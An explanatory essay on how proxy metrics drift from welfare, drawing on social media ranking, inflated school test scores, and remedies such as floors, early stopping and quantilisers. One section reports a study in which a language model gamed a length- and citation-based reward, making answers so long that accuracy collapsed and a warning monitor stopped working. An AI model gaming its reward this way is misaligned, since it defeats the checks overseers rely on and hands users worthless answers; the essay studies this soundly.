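A social media platform that earns money from advertising has a reason to show people posts that hold their attention. It therefore often ranks posts by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, likes and shares each post is likely to attract. Users' welfare depends on much else, including whether they are glad to have seen a post.

Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested Twitter's ranking algorithm on about 800 users in early 2023. Each user rated the posts that the algorithm ranked highest for them and the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the most recent ones. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the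 chosen posts and 38 per cent of the most recent ones, and users reported that the chosen posts made them feel worse about that side.

Users slightly preferred the program's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political posts. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people wanted to see in general, but a poor one for politics, where people often reply to things that annoy them. Each user rated both sets at about the same time, so the ranking explains the difference. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have made the selection worse on another dimension by giving users more posts that agreed with their own side.

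The experiment shows which existing posts a program selects, but it did not test whether people write differently to get selected. Nguyen thinks they do. An interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) gives social media as an example of value capture, in which someone joins a platform to connect with people and then becomes obsessed with its numbers. If many users do this, engagement ranking will also change what people post, and comparing two ways of sorting the same posts will miss that effect.

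Ratings of individual posts do not establish lasting harm. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political polarisation did not measurably change.

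## How to tell that a metric has stopped tracking welfare

Researchers worked out what England's waiting-time targets had done only years later, from whatever records happened to exist. An evaluator who suspects over-fitting will have better evidence if the preparations begin before the target does:

1. Record a baseline on several dimensions, including some that the target omits. A few years of figures are better than one, because a single reading can't show that health was already getting worse.
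2. Keep a held-out measure, which is a measure of the same quality that earns nobody a reward. For waiting times, it could be a survey of patients.
3. Compare the two trends over the same period and for similar people. If the target rises much faster than the held-out measure, part of the gain is probably specific to the target.
4. Look at the dimensions that compete with the target for staff, money or hours, since effort is most likely to shift away from those.
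5. Ask the people affected. Staff usually know how they raised a number, and the people they serve may know what they lost.

American schools are a good example. Many states reward or punish schools according to a state test, while the federal government runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has few consequences for anyone. Only a sample of pupils take NAEP, each answers only some of the questions, and no pupil or school gets a score, so teachers have little to gain from preparing a class for it.

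### An old test, given again

One American school district replaced its official test in 1986, so researchers could use the old test as a held-out measure. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, call the old test C and its replacement B. Both were ordinary multiple-choice tests from commercial publishers. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders (aged eight or nine) in 36 of the district's schools.

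The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade, which is about when the district held its tests. The median school's mathematics scores were:

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, in its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, in its first year as the official test | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, still the official test | 4.3 |
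| 1990 | C, as a held-out measure | 3.8 |

The official figures show a drop followed by a full recovery. But on Test C, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. Teachers had prepared the 1986 pupils for Test C, so this gap doesn't prove that the 1990 pupils knew less mathematics. After the researchers adjusted for Test C's older national norms, its 1990 score was 3.7, six months below the score on Test B. The median school had also scored 3.7 on Test B before teachers were used to that test. The two scales don't match exactly, but this suggests that most of the recovery was specific to Test B.

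Pupils might have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a second version of Test B a few weeks after the official one. Their scores differed from their official results by no more than a month, so low effort is unlikely to explain the six-month gap, unless the extra practice offset its effect.

The reading results were less clear. Scores on Test C had again fallen by four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. Official reading scores had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain to inflate.

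### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky could put a school's entire staff on probation over poor results in its state testing programme, KIRIS. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron studied how much of the state's large gains represented real learning. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP, a national test. Education Week (1998) reported that researchers had also asked why the state's yearly gains did not appear in the ACT, a college-entrance exam.

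Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers likewise attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to any improvement in knowledge or skills.

Texas required pupils to pass its state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and used the scores to appraise teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the fourth-graders of 1998 with those of 1994 on both TAAS and NAEP. It divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores to put gains on the two tests in a common unit.

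To find the share of a gain that carried over, divide the gain on the held-out measure by the gain on the target. For fourth-grade reading:

| Pupils | Gain on NAEP | Gain on TAAS | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.13 | 0.31 | 42% |
| Black and Hispanic | 0.15 | up to 0.49 | as little as 31% |

These shares include progress that Texas shared with the rest of the country. White pupils' NAEP gain in Texas was 0.08 larger than the national one, which implies a national gain of about 0.05. If we assume they would have gained the same 0.05 on TAAS anyway, the share of the additional TAAS gain that carried over to NAEP is 0.08/0.26, or 31 per cent. For Black and Hispanic pupils the share is zero or less, because their NAEP gain was no larger than the national one.

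The mathematics results were more encouraging. Fourth-graders in Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain, but their TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998 were much larger. Texas could reasonably claim progress in mathematics, but less than TAAS showed.

The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between white and Black pupils. On NAEP, the gap was about one standard deviation and growing slightly. On TAAS, it was shrinking fast, and by 1998 it was about half as large.

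### When the metric fails for schools but not for pupils

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS. They then calculated how closely the results agreed across pupils and across school averages.

| Correlation between | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Outside mathematics test and outside science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
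| TAAS mathematics and outside mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Two tests usually agree better on school averages than on individual pupils' scores, because averaging removes much of the luck. The outside tests followed this pattern. But a school's average on TAAS mathematics was almost unrelated to its average on the outside mathematics test, although the state was using TAAS to judge schools. This may be because schools differed more in how they prepared pupils for TAAS than in how much mathematics they taught. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from their 20 schools, which were not a representative sample. Still, an evaluator should run this check at the level where the rewards apply, because a metric can remain fairly informative about individuals after it has stopped being informative about institutions.

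### The defence that the tests cover different material

Supporters of a state test can reply that it covers the state's own curriculum and NAEP does not. If teachers concentrate on that curriculum, students should gain more on the state test than on NAEP, and the difference may be real learning. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail, so their figures alone can't rule this out.

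Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that a test can match the curriculum perfectly and still produce inflated scores, because it covers only part of what people use it to judge. Suppose a curriculum has 100 topics and the state test predictably covers the same 40 each year. Pupils start out knowing half of the tested topics and half of the untested ones. Teachers then move time to the tested topics, and pupils end up knowing 36 of those 40 but only 20 of the other 60. The score rises from 50 to 90 per cent, while knowledge of the whole curriculum rises from 50 to 56 per cent. The gain in knowledge is only 15 per cent of the gain in the score, although every question was about something the state wanted taught.

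Teaching to the test is close to over-fitting in the strict sense, since teachers fit their lessons to the sample of the subject that the test covers. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005), Koretz concludes that aligning a test with the curriculum does not protect its scores from inflation.

The 1991 study has the best evidence against the defence. Koretz and colleagues wrote an alternative test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, and used results from two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. One district had low-stakes testing, and the other had high-stakes testing but did not use Test B. After this adjustment, pupils in the original district scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading on the alternative test than on Test B, and different content can't explain these gaps.

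Even Koretz's opponents accept that test scores become inflated. *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, in Nonpartisan Education Review, calls score inflation real and common but disputes that high stakes cause it. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, from the same journal, considers other possible causes, such as lax test security. This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for detecting inflation, since a gain from leaked questions is no more use to pupils than one from coaching.

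In later research across 25 states, increases in testing pressure were followed by no gains in reading on NAEP, but were weakly linked to later gains in fourth-grade mathematics. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, treat it as settled that evidence of a test's validity under low stakes is not enough to justify using it under high stakes. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the check after the rewards begin.

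### A running statistic

The school studies compared two or three points in time. With more frequent data, an evaluator can calculate the correlation between the proxy and true quality over a recent window of readings, and update it as new readings arrive. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did this for a language model they trained on yes-or-no legal questions. The model's reward depended only on the length of its answers and the number of citations and legal terms in them. The researchers separately logged a true score of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

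They also calculated a "Regret Gap", which is the rise in the proxy minus the rise that the change in true quality would justify. The exchange rate between the two comes from an early period when they supposedly moved together. We can calculate both statistics for the invented country from the start of this account, where 10 points of national income used to go with 5 points of welfare:

| National income | Actual welfare | Correlation over the last three readings | Regret Gap |
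|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | – | 0 |
| 110 | 54 | – | 2 |
| 120 | 56 | 0.98 | 8 |
| 130 | 56 | 0.87 | 18 |
| 140 | 53 | −0.87 | 34 |
| 150 | 47 | −0.98 | 56 |

At an income of 130, for example, the proxy has risen by 30 points and welfare by 6. At the old rate, a 6-point rise in welfare would go with a 12-point rise in income, so the gap is 30 − 12 = 18 points.

The correlation is still 0.98 at an income of 120, although the latest 10 points of income added only 2 points of welfare instead of 5. Correlation measures whether two numbers move together, not how much one changes with the other, so it can miss the mildest kind of divergence. The Regret Gap shows this divergence from the first step, but it keeps growing even while welfare is rising, so a positive gap doesn't mean the government should stop.

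In the legal experiment, the proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true score stayed near zero. Accuracy on new questions fell from 50 to 7 per cent, almost entirely because the model stopped giving a yes or no. Its answers had grown so long that they hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. By the end, the correlation was −0.02 and the Regret Gap was 1.1. However, the correlation had been near zero for most of the training, so it shows that the proxy was a poor guide throughout but doesn't identify when it failed.

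Sahoo and Shenk set the exchange rate for the Regret Gap during the first tenth of training, assuming that the proxy and true quality still moved together then. But in their own checks on held-out questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent in that period. They should have set the rate before training began, just as a government needs a baseline from before it introduces a target. They also used only one model and one training run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models or runs.

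Both statistics require some data on true quality. Sahoo and Shenk had this because every question had a correct answer. A government would have to pay for something similar, such as long interviews and independent health checks in a sample of towns. It wouldn't need these every month, but without any it could only compare the proxy with other proxies.

Sampling many towns is also better than waiting for annual national figures. With ten independent readings, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation above 0.63 or below -0.63 about one time in twenty. National figures are even more misleading, because any two that both rise over time will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

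### Why detection fails

The damaged dimension may have no indicator. Governments often leave a dimension out of a target because it is hard to measure, which makes it just as hard to include in the checks. The English eye clinic's figures for new patients, for instance, didn't show that other patients were going blind. A held-out measure of the targeted dimension doesn't solve this problem. A NAEP reading test can show that reading scores are inflated, but not that a school has given up music.

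Harm can also be delayed. A city that stops maintaining its sewers saves money immediately, and its residents may stay healthy for years. By the time they fall ill, the officials who met the target may have been promoted, and the baseline may be too old to be much use. Neth raises this delay as a problem for the otherwise sensible policy of pursuing a proxy until things start to get worse and then stopping.

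Even an evaluator who can see welfare falling may not know why. Neth points out that the target might be doing good while hostile people or a natural disaster do more harm. Good luck can also hide the damage from a bad target. Outside events may also prevent a government from depleting everything it doesn't measure, or push society into conditions where the proxy no longer works. Neth thinks it would be unwise to rely on such events to help, and leaves open how to tell whether the target caused a change in welfare.

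A comparison group often helps show whether a target has harmed welfare. Suppose an epidemic lowers a health score by 5 points in provinces without a growth target and by 2 points in similar provinces with one. The target then seems to have protected health, even though health got worse in the provinces that had it. If those provinces had lost 8 points instead, the target would probably be responsible for some of the loss. But a national target leaves no provinces without one to compare, and other countries differ in many ways. Comparing Texas with the nation has a milder version of this problem, because several other states had also attached rewards to their tests.

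Finally, a held-out measure can become a target. Ho and Polikoff describe NAEP as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", since politicians care about the published results. If a state began to pay schools for NAEP gains, teachers would have a reason to study its questions, and the evaluator would need another measure. Neal (2013) argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that using one test both to measure pupils and to judge their teachers creates this problem. Keeping tests similar from year to year makes scores easier to compare but also makes the tests easier to coach for.

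A measure can fail even if nobody rewards it. Sahoo and Shenk built a warning score to show when answers looked more expert than they were. It had no effect on training, but it depended on the same features as the reward, mainly length. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, and the score no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Signs of a false alarm

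Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, while the share of pupils excluded from the test rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent. If schools had left out more weak readers, the average could have risen without anyone reading better. Lauress Wise used the state's own test to estimate how the exclusions affected the result. According to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, the government-funded analysis concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

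A change in who takes a held-out test can also make a sound target look inflated. If more weak pupils start taking the test, its average may not change even though every pupil improves. The evaluator should compare similar pupils before drawing conclusions about the target.

Chance is another possibility. The standard error of Kentucky's 5.9-point gain was 2.1 points, so the true gain could plausibly have been between 2 and 10 points. Any estimate of the share that carried over would vary about fivefold across that range. One disappointing reading from a held-out measure is therefore weak evidence that the metric has stopped tracking welfare, especially if the next reading recovers.

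A gap between the target metric and a held-out measure probably reflects a difference between the two measures if it existed before the target began and has not grown since, or if it is growing just as fast in places without the target. When a new test replaces an old one, harder norms can lower scores even if pupils know as much as before. If many pupils already get nearly full marks on the held-out test, they have little room to show further progress. In Texas, some pupils had instead reached the top of the state test, the TAAS, so the measured TAAS gains were, if anything, too small.

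An evaluator can also check which questions account for the difference. A state might add statistics to its curriculum and find that pupils improve mainly on statistics questions of kinds they have not practised. That gain is probably real, even though a held-out test without statistics does not measure it.

A falling correlation also needs careful interpretation, because a metric can become less informative while welfare improves. For example, if every hospital cuts its waits to under three hours, the remaining differences in waits may be mostly luck.

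## Ways to limit over-fitting, and what each costs

An evaluator who has good evidence that a target is doing harm cannot simply replace it with one that covers everything people care about. As Neth explains, a function that broad is too complicated to write down, but a narrower one is open to proxy failure.

A minister could try to escape the dilemma by keeping her preferences consistent without writing a function down, but Neth argues that this gives her very little guidance, because she could be maximising any function. Consistency requires, for example, that if she prefers a clinic to a road and a road to a stadium, she also prefers the clinic to the stadium. Theorems in decision theory show that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions of this kind acts as if she were maximising some function. A minister who always chose the highest national income, whatever happened to health,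 would meet them.

The practical remedies therefore start from an incomplete target and try to limit the damage.

### Measuring more dimensions

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, calculated what a video platform would give up if it pursued quality as well as engagement. They used data on 39,817 YouTube videos and gave each video two scores:

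- **Engagement** is the logarithm of the number of views divided by 100,000. A video with fewer views than that gets a negative score, to reflect the cost of hosting it.
- **Quality** is 0.95 minus the estimated probability that the video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. The estimates came from a program that had learned from 541 videos labelled by hand.

In Rolf and colleagues' model, the platform promotes a video if the weighted average of its engagement and quality scores is at least zero. They varied the weight on quality to find the best available combinations of total engagement and average quality. A platform that had pursued only engagement could raise average quality by 1.1 per cent by giving up 0.1 per cent of engagement. Once quality had 80 per cent of the weight, the platform lost 5.2 per cent of engagement if it raised average quality by another 0.3 per cent.

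The first improvements in quality lose almost no engagement because many videos have close to 100,000 views. Adding or dropping one of these barely changes total engagement, so the platform can choose among them by quality.

The quality score is a narrow proxy, since a dull video scores as well as an excellent one if neither mentions a conspiracy. Promoting another harmless video can add as much as 0.95 to total quality, but dropping one that certainly promotes a conspiracy theory adds only 0.05, so most of the improvement probably came from promoting more harmless videos. Even with 80 per cent of the weight on quality, the formula would promote a video that was certain to be promoting a conspiracy theory if it had 200,000 views. The figures are calculated from existing view counts, so they don't show how viewers or video makers would respond.

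Adding a badly measured dimension can do harm. Rolf and colleagues ran a similar exercise on abalone, a shellfish, in which profit depended on meat and shell, and harvesting older animals counted as more sustainable. A program trained on 33 animals predicted both scores well enough to be useful. When it was trained on only 16, its predictions of sustainability were so poor that giving them any weight made the harvest less sustainable. Older abalone also tend to be more profitable, so profit alone was probably a better guide to age than the poor predictions.

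More measurement can also reduce the error in a dimension the target already covers, as larger surveys did for the health ministry's pilot schemes.

Michael Jensen's objection to giving managers several objectives applies here too. A manager told to maximise both market share and profit can't work out what to charge if cutting prices raises one and lowers the other. Jensen wanted managers to pursue one objective, the long-run market value of the firm. He expected this to serve society as long as there were no monopolies and no costs for outsiders. A government can't adopt the same solution, because dealing with monopolies and pollution is part of its job.

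Jensen's objection is right for lists of goals without weights, but it doesn't apply to Rolf and colleagues' method, which determines exactly which videos to promote once someone has chosen the weight. A weighted average is still a single score, though, and optimising it can still do harm if the weights are wrong.

Some dimensions will also remain unmeasured. Machine-learning researchers sometimes use several proxies at once and require good results on all of them, but Neth points out that the set can still miss something important. If a clinic starts counting follow-up appointments as well as new patients, its staff may spend less time training junior nurses to make room for the extra appointments.

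### Setting floors

A government could instead keep income as its only target but require health to stay above a set minimum. Suppose that, in a two-dimension version of the fixed-resource model, welfare is income plus health, and the squares of income and health can add up to at most 100. The government then raises income as far as the health minimum allows.

| Floor under health | Final income | Final health | Welfare | Income lost per extra unit of health, at this point |
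|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 2 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 4 | 13.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 9 | 13.4 | 2.1 |

A floor of 2 raises welfare by 1.8 and lowers income by only 0.2 units. Welfare is highest, at 14.1, with a floor of about 7.1, but the floor doesn't have to be exact, since any value between 4 and 9 brings welfare above 13.

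But health always ends exactly at the floor. If health was at 8 before the government set a floor of 4, it could fall by half and still meet the floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version, in which the optimiser must keep every unmeasured dimension at its present level. If the measured dimensions contribute to the proxy in the same way as they contribute to welfare, every gain in the proxy is a gain in welfare, because nothing else changes. But this also rules out trades that would raise welfare. If society starts with income at 2 and health at 9.8, freezing health leaves welfare at 11.8, although 14.1 is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it would be hard to avoid affecting the many dimensions that nobody has listed.

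Choosing a floor for health means choosing an exchange rate between health and income, as the last column of the table shows. A government with a floor of 6 refuses to give up a unit of health for 0.75 units of income, and one with a floor of 9 refuses even 2.1. Rolf and colleagues prove a similar result for lenders. A lender that maximises profit while approving two groups at nearly equal rates makes the same decisions as one that puts a positive value on lending to the disadvantaged group and a negative value on lending to the other. The closer the two rates have to be, the more weight those values get. Statisticians can calculate how much income would be lost under each floor, but elected ministers should choose the floor, after asking the people who would bear the loss.

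Ministers may also set floors that a country can't meet at the same time. Floors of 8 for both income and health would need 128 units of resources when only 100 are available. A recession can make a previously achievable pair of floors impossible, so ministers should decide in advance which one to relax.

Floors don't stop people from falsifying figures. England's maximum waiting times and China's limits on accidental deaths were both floors, and both probably led some people to alter the numbers.

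### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a series of incomplete proxies can lead to the best possible state. Their rule uses the sensitivity of each dimension, which is the welfare that one more unit of resources would add there. It works in rounds:

1. Find the dimensions with the highest and the lowest sensitivity.
2. Build a proxy from these two alone, valuing them as welfare does, and hold all the others constant.
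3. Let the optimiser raise this proxy for a limited time, then go back to the first step.

Suppose society in the four-dimension example starts with 9 units of income, 3 each of health and company, and 1 of environment, which uses all the resources. Environment is the most sensitive dimension because it has the lowest value, and income is the least sensitive because it has the highest.

| Round | Dimensions in the proxy | Income | Health | Company | Environment | Welfare |
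|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | Income, environment | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 2 | Income, health | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.4 | 19.4 |
| 3 | Company, environment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Welfare reaches its maximum even though no proxy covers more than two dimensions. Each round moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

In another version, the proxy covers only the most sensitive dimensions, and the optimiser can change the others. Each round still raises welfare if the designer revises the proxy before the optimiser moves far, and if the optimiser doesn't waste resources. A wasteful optimiser might destroy a lot of health for a tiny rise in income. The only safe course would then be to switch it off immediately, which would gain nothing.

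Neth objects that the rule requires the information people lacked when they turned to a proxy. The government has to be able to measure every dimension, because any of them may become the most sensitive and because it can't hold a dimension constant without observing it. It also has to know how much each dimension contributes to welfare. The proof also relies on the compactness condition that Neth rejects.

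These objections show that the guarantee does not hold, but a government can often tell which dimension it has neglected most without measuring welfare precisely. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. China's decision to add sulphur dioxide to officials' targets is an example, although its revised targets for rivers still left out heavy metals.

Frequent revision interrupts the series of comparable figures, and managers who expect a target to disappear soon have little reason to make lasting improvements. Officials can also drop a target just before it exposes their failure, so they should keep publishing the old figures for some years.

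Critics may call any revision of a metric moving the goalposts. Neth defends the practice in debates about machine intelligence, where sceptics often reject a test after a program passes it. If the program passed without being generally intelligent, the test was an imperfect proxy, and looking for a better one is reasonable.

### Stopping early

A government can also keep its target but pursue it less hard. Machine-learning researchers do something similar with early stopping. They monitor a model's error on data held out from training, and stop training when that error starts to rise. Sohl-Dickstein considers this the best single protection against severe over-fitting in machine learning.

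Neth describes an equivalent for policy, in which the government pursues the best proxy it has, stops if welfare starts to fall, and looks for a better proxy before resuming. The government needs to know only whether welfare is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell. Welfare may also fall from the start, and laws and contracts may oblige officials to continue after they notice a fall.

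Karwowski and colleagues developed a method that works without observing the true goal, but it requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the goal. In the example of the walker who wants to go east, this means she knows that her faulty compass is wrong by at most an angle θ. Each time she has to change direction, she works out how far a kilometre in the new direction would take her towards the compass's east. If the answer is less than sin θ kilometres, she stops, because continuing could take her away from her goal.

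In the field with the diagonal fence, she gets these results if she knows exactly how wrong her compass is but not in which direction:

| Direction of the compass | Error | Minimum progress per km | Actual progress per km along the fence | Distance east if she stops | Distance east if she goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps north for each step east | 63° | 0.89 | 0.32 | 3.3 km | 0 km |
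| One step north for every two steps east | 27° | 0.45 | 0.32 | 6.7 km | 10 km |

Stopping at the fence preserves all her eastward progress if she has the worse compass, but gives up a third of the distance she could have covered if she has the better one. She can't tell these cases apart, so under the rule she must stop in both.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same simulated worlds, and it prevented every fall in the true reward. But it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal.

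The protection depends on how accurately the angle is estimated. If the proxy is further from the goal than the limit allows, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive but accurate assessments, such as expert judgements. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. A government might accept the loss this method causes when it regulates nuclear power, but probably not when it plans bus routes.

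### Choosing at random among good options

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a system that chooses at random among options that score well instead of taking the top one. A government could apply the idea by collecting the policies that experienced officials would normally propose, ranking them by score, and drawing one at random from the top tenth.

Choosing a policy at random from the top-scoring tenth of the pool makes any one policy at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the whole pool. If one proposal in 1,000 in the pool would cause a disaster, the chance of a disaster is at most one in 100, even if every disastrous proposal scores in the top tenth. A government that always chooses the top-scoring policy has no such guarantee, because that policy may be one of the disastrous ones.

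Whether randomising raises or lowers the average result depends on the errors in the score. In the earlier pool where half the policies improve welfare and half do nothing, the chance of choosing a useful one is as follows:

| Error in the score | Random draw from the top tenth | Highest scorer among a million policies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87% | over 99% |
| Power law | 72% | about 50% |

A random draw therefore helps when huge errors are fairly common, but reduces the benefit when they are rare. A government that doesn't know which case applies can accept the smaller benefit in exchange for protection against huge errors.

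Taylor's guarantee depends on most of the options in the pool being safe. If a ministry submits fifty versions of its favourite scheme, the draw is more likely to pick that scheme. The risks also add up over repeated decisions. If 100 independent decisions each carry a one in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. Most ministers would also be reluctant to tell a town that it had lost its new hospital in a lottery to a town with a lower score.

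### Friction and noise

Sohl-Dickstein suggested borrowing other methods from machine learning. One common method is to penalise large parameters, which discourages extreme behaviour in a model. He compared this to friction in society, such as a small charge for every email or a court fee that rises steeply with the number of lawsuits an organisation brings. Another is to add random noise during training so that a model can't fit every detail. His social equivalents include holding tests on unannounced dates and choosing partly at random among applicants to competitive schools, so that applicants would gain less from endlessly polishing their applications.

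These are analogies, and he presented no tests of them as policies. He conceded that some might not be good ideas. He also warned against copying the machine-learning remedy of making models much larger, because institutions that become better at pursuing the wrong goal may do more harm.

Adding noise to a measure is most promising where people exploit its predictability. In the invented curriculum of 100 topics, the score was inflated because the state test always covered the same 40. If the state drew 40 topics at random each year and kept them secret, the average score would match what pupils knew of the whole curriculum, and teachers would have no reason to neglect the 60 topics that the old test left out.

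The drawback would be a less precise score. Chance in the draw would typically move a pupil's result by about six percentage points, and it would be harder to compare one year with another. A state could accept this when it judges schools over several years, but less easily when one test decides whether a pupil graduates.

Friction is a less selective remedy, since a charge for email deters useful messages as well as junk. A steep court fee would also hurt a tenants' union with many good cases. Even the original technique can fail when people respond to it, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

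### Using judgement and rules instead of a score

In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue that sophisticated algorithms that deal with people should not optimise just one number. They suggest copying the legal system, which prohibits particular harms, reacts to new ones and relies on trusted judges to settle conflicts case by case.

They compare this with medicine. A doctor runs many tests and tries to bring the results into normal ranges, which vary between patients, rather than maximise one health score. When these aims conflict, the doctor decides which is most urgent for the patient. Blood pressure may matter more than blood fats for one person, and controlling diabetes may matter more than either for another.

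A prohibition limits over-fitting because nobody gains by going further than it requires. Once a factory has stopped dumping waste in a river, it can't score any higher on that rule. A ban on delaying urgent follow-up appointments could have protected patients at the English eye clinic without anyone having to decide how many new patients each urgent follow-up was worth.

Legislators often prohibit something only after it has hurt someone. Kloumann and Tygert stress that authorities have to react fast, but also accept that boundaries may fail when too many people push against them. Prohibitions also don't help when every option is legal, as when a minister has to divide a budget between two good programmes.

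Part of their argument is that people don't maximise a single number themselves. Someone who compares universities on several criteria may end up with circular preferences, just as a vote among dimensions can. This is a fair description of many people, but it doesn't follow that a government should decide the same way, because it may need to be more consistent than the people it serves.

Kloumann and Tygert accept that laws can't be fully consistent, but inconsistent judgements can waste resources, for example when ministries use different unstated weights. Discretion also leaves room for prejudice and favours. If a planning inspector turns down an applicant because he dislikes her family, she may never prove it. With a published score, she could at least show that a lower-scoring neighbour had succeeded. Kloumann and Tygert warn at length about people who manipulate statistics but say little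 about biased judges, and they give no data on which is worse. One compromise is to show inspectors the score and let them depart from it if they publish their reasons. Publishing reasons takes time, and busy inspectors may simply follow the score.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

An evaluator should choose a remedy according to what is driving the metric and welfare apart.

| Remedy | Scarcity | Selection on error | Human response |
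|---|---|---|---|
| Measure more dimensions | Protects the added dimensions if the weights are reasonable | Helps if it makes the score more accurate | Draws effort to the added dimensions, perhaps away from those still unmeasured |
| Set floors | Limits losses in the dimensions that have floors | Little effect | Limits shifts of effort but encourages false figures near the limit |
| Revise the proxy | Moves resources to neglected dimensions | Helps if each revision uses fresh data | Works until people adapt to the new target |
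| Stop early | Prevents the most damaging trades | Helps if errors have heavy tails or depend on welfare | Helps if it also reduces the rewards for a high score |
| Choose at random among good options | Makes extreme trades unlikely if they are rare in the pool | Helps if errors have heavy tails, but costs some gains if they are normal | Reduces the reward for reaching the very top |
| Add friction or noise | Friction can make extreme trades more expensive | Noise makes the score less accurate | Noise makes a predictable measure harder to exploit |
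| Use judgement and rules | Protects whatever the rules cover or the judges notice | Helps if judges are sceptical of surprising scores | Stops known tricks but not new ones |
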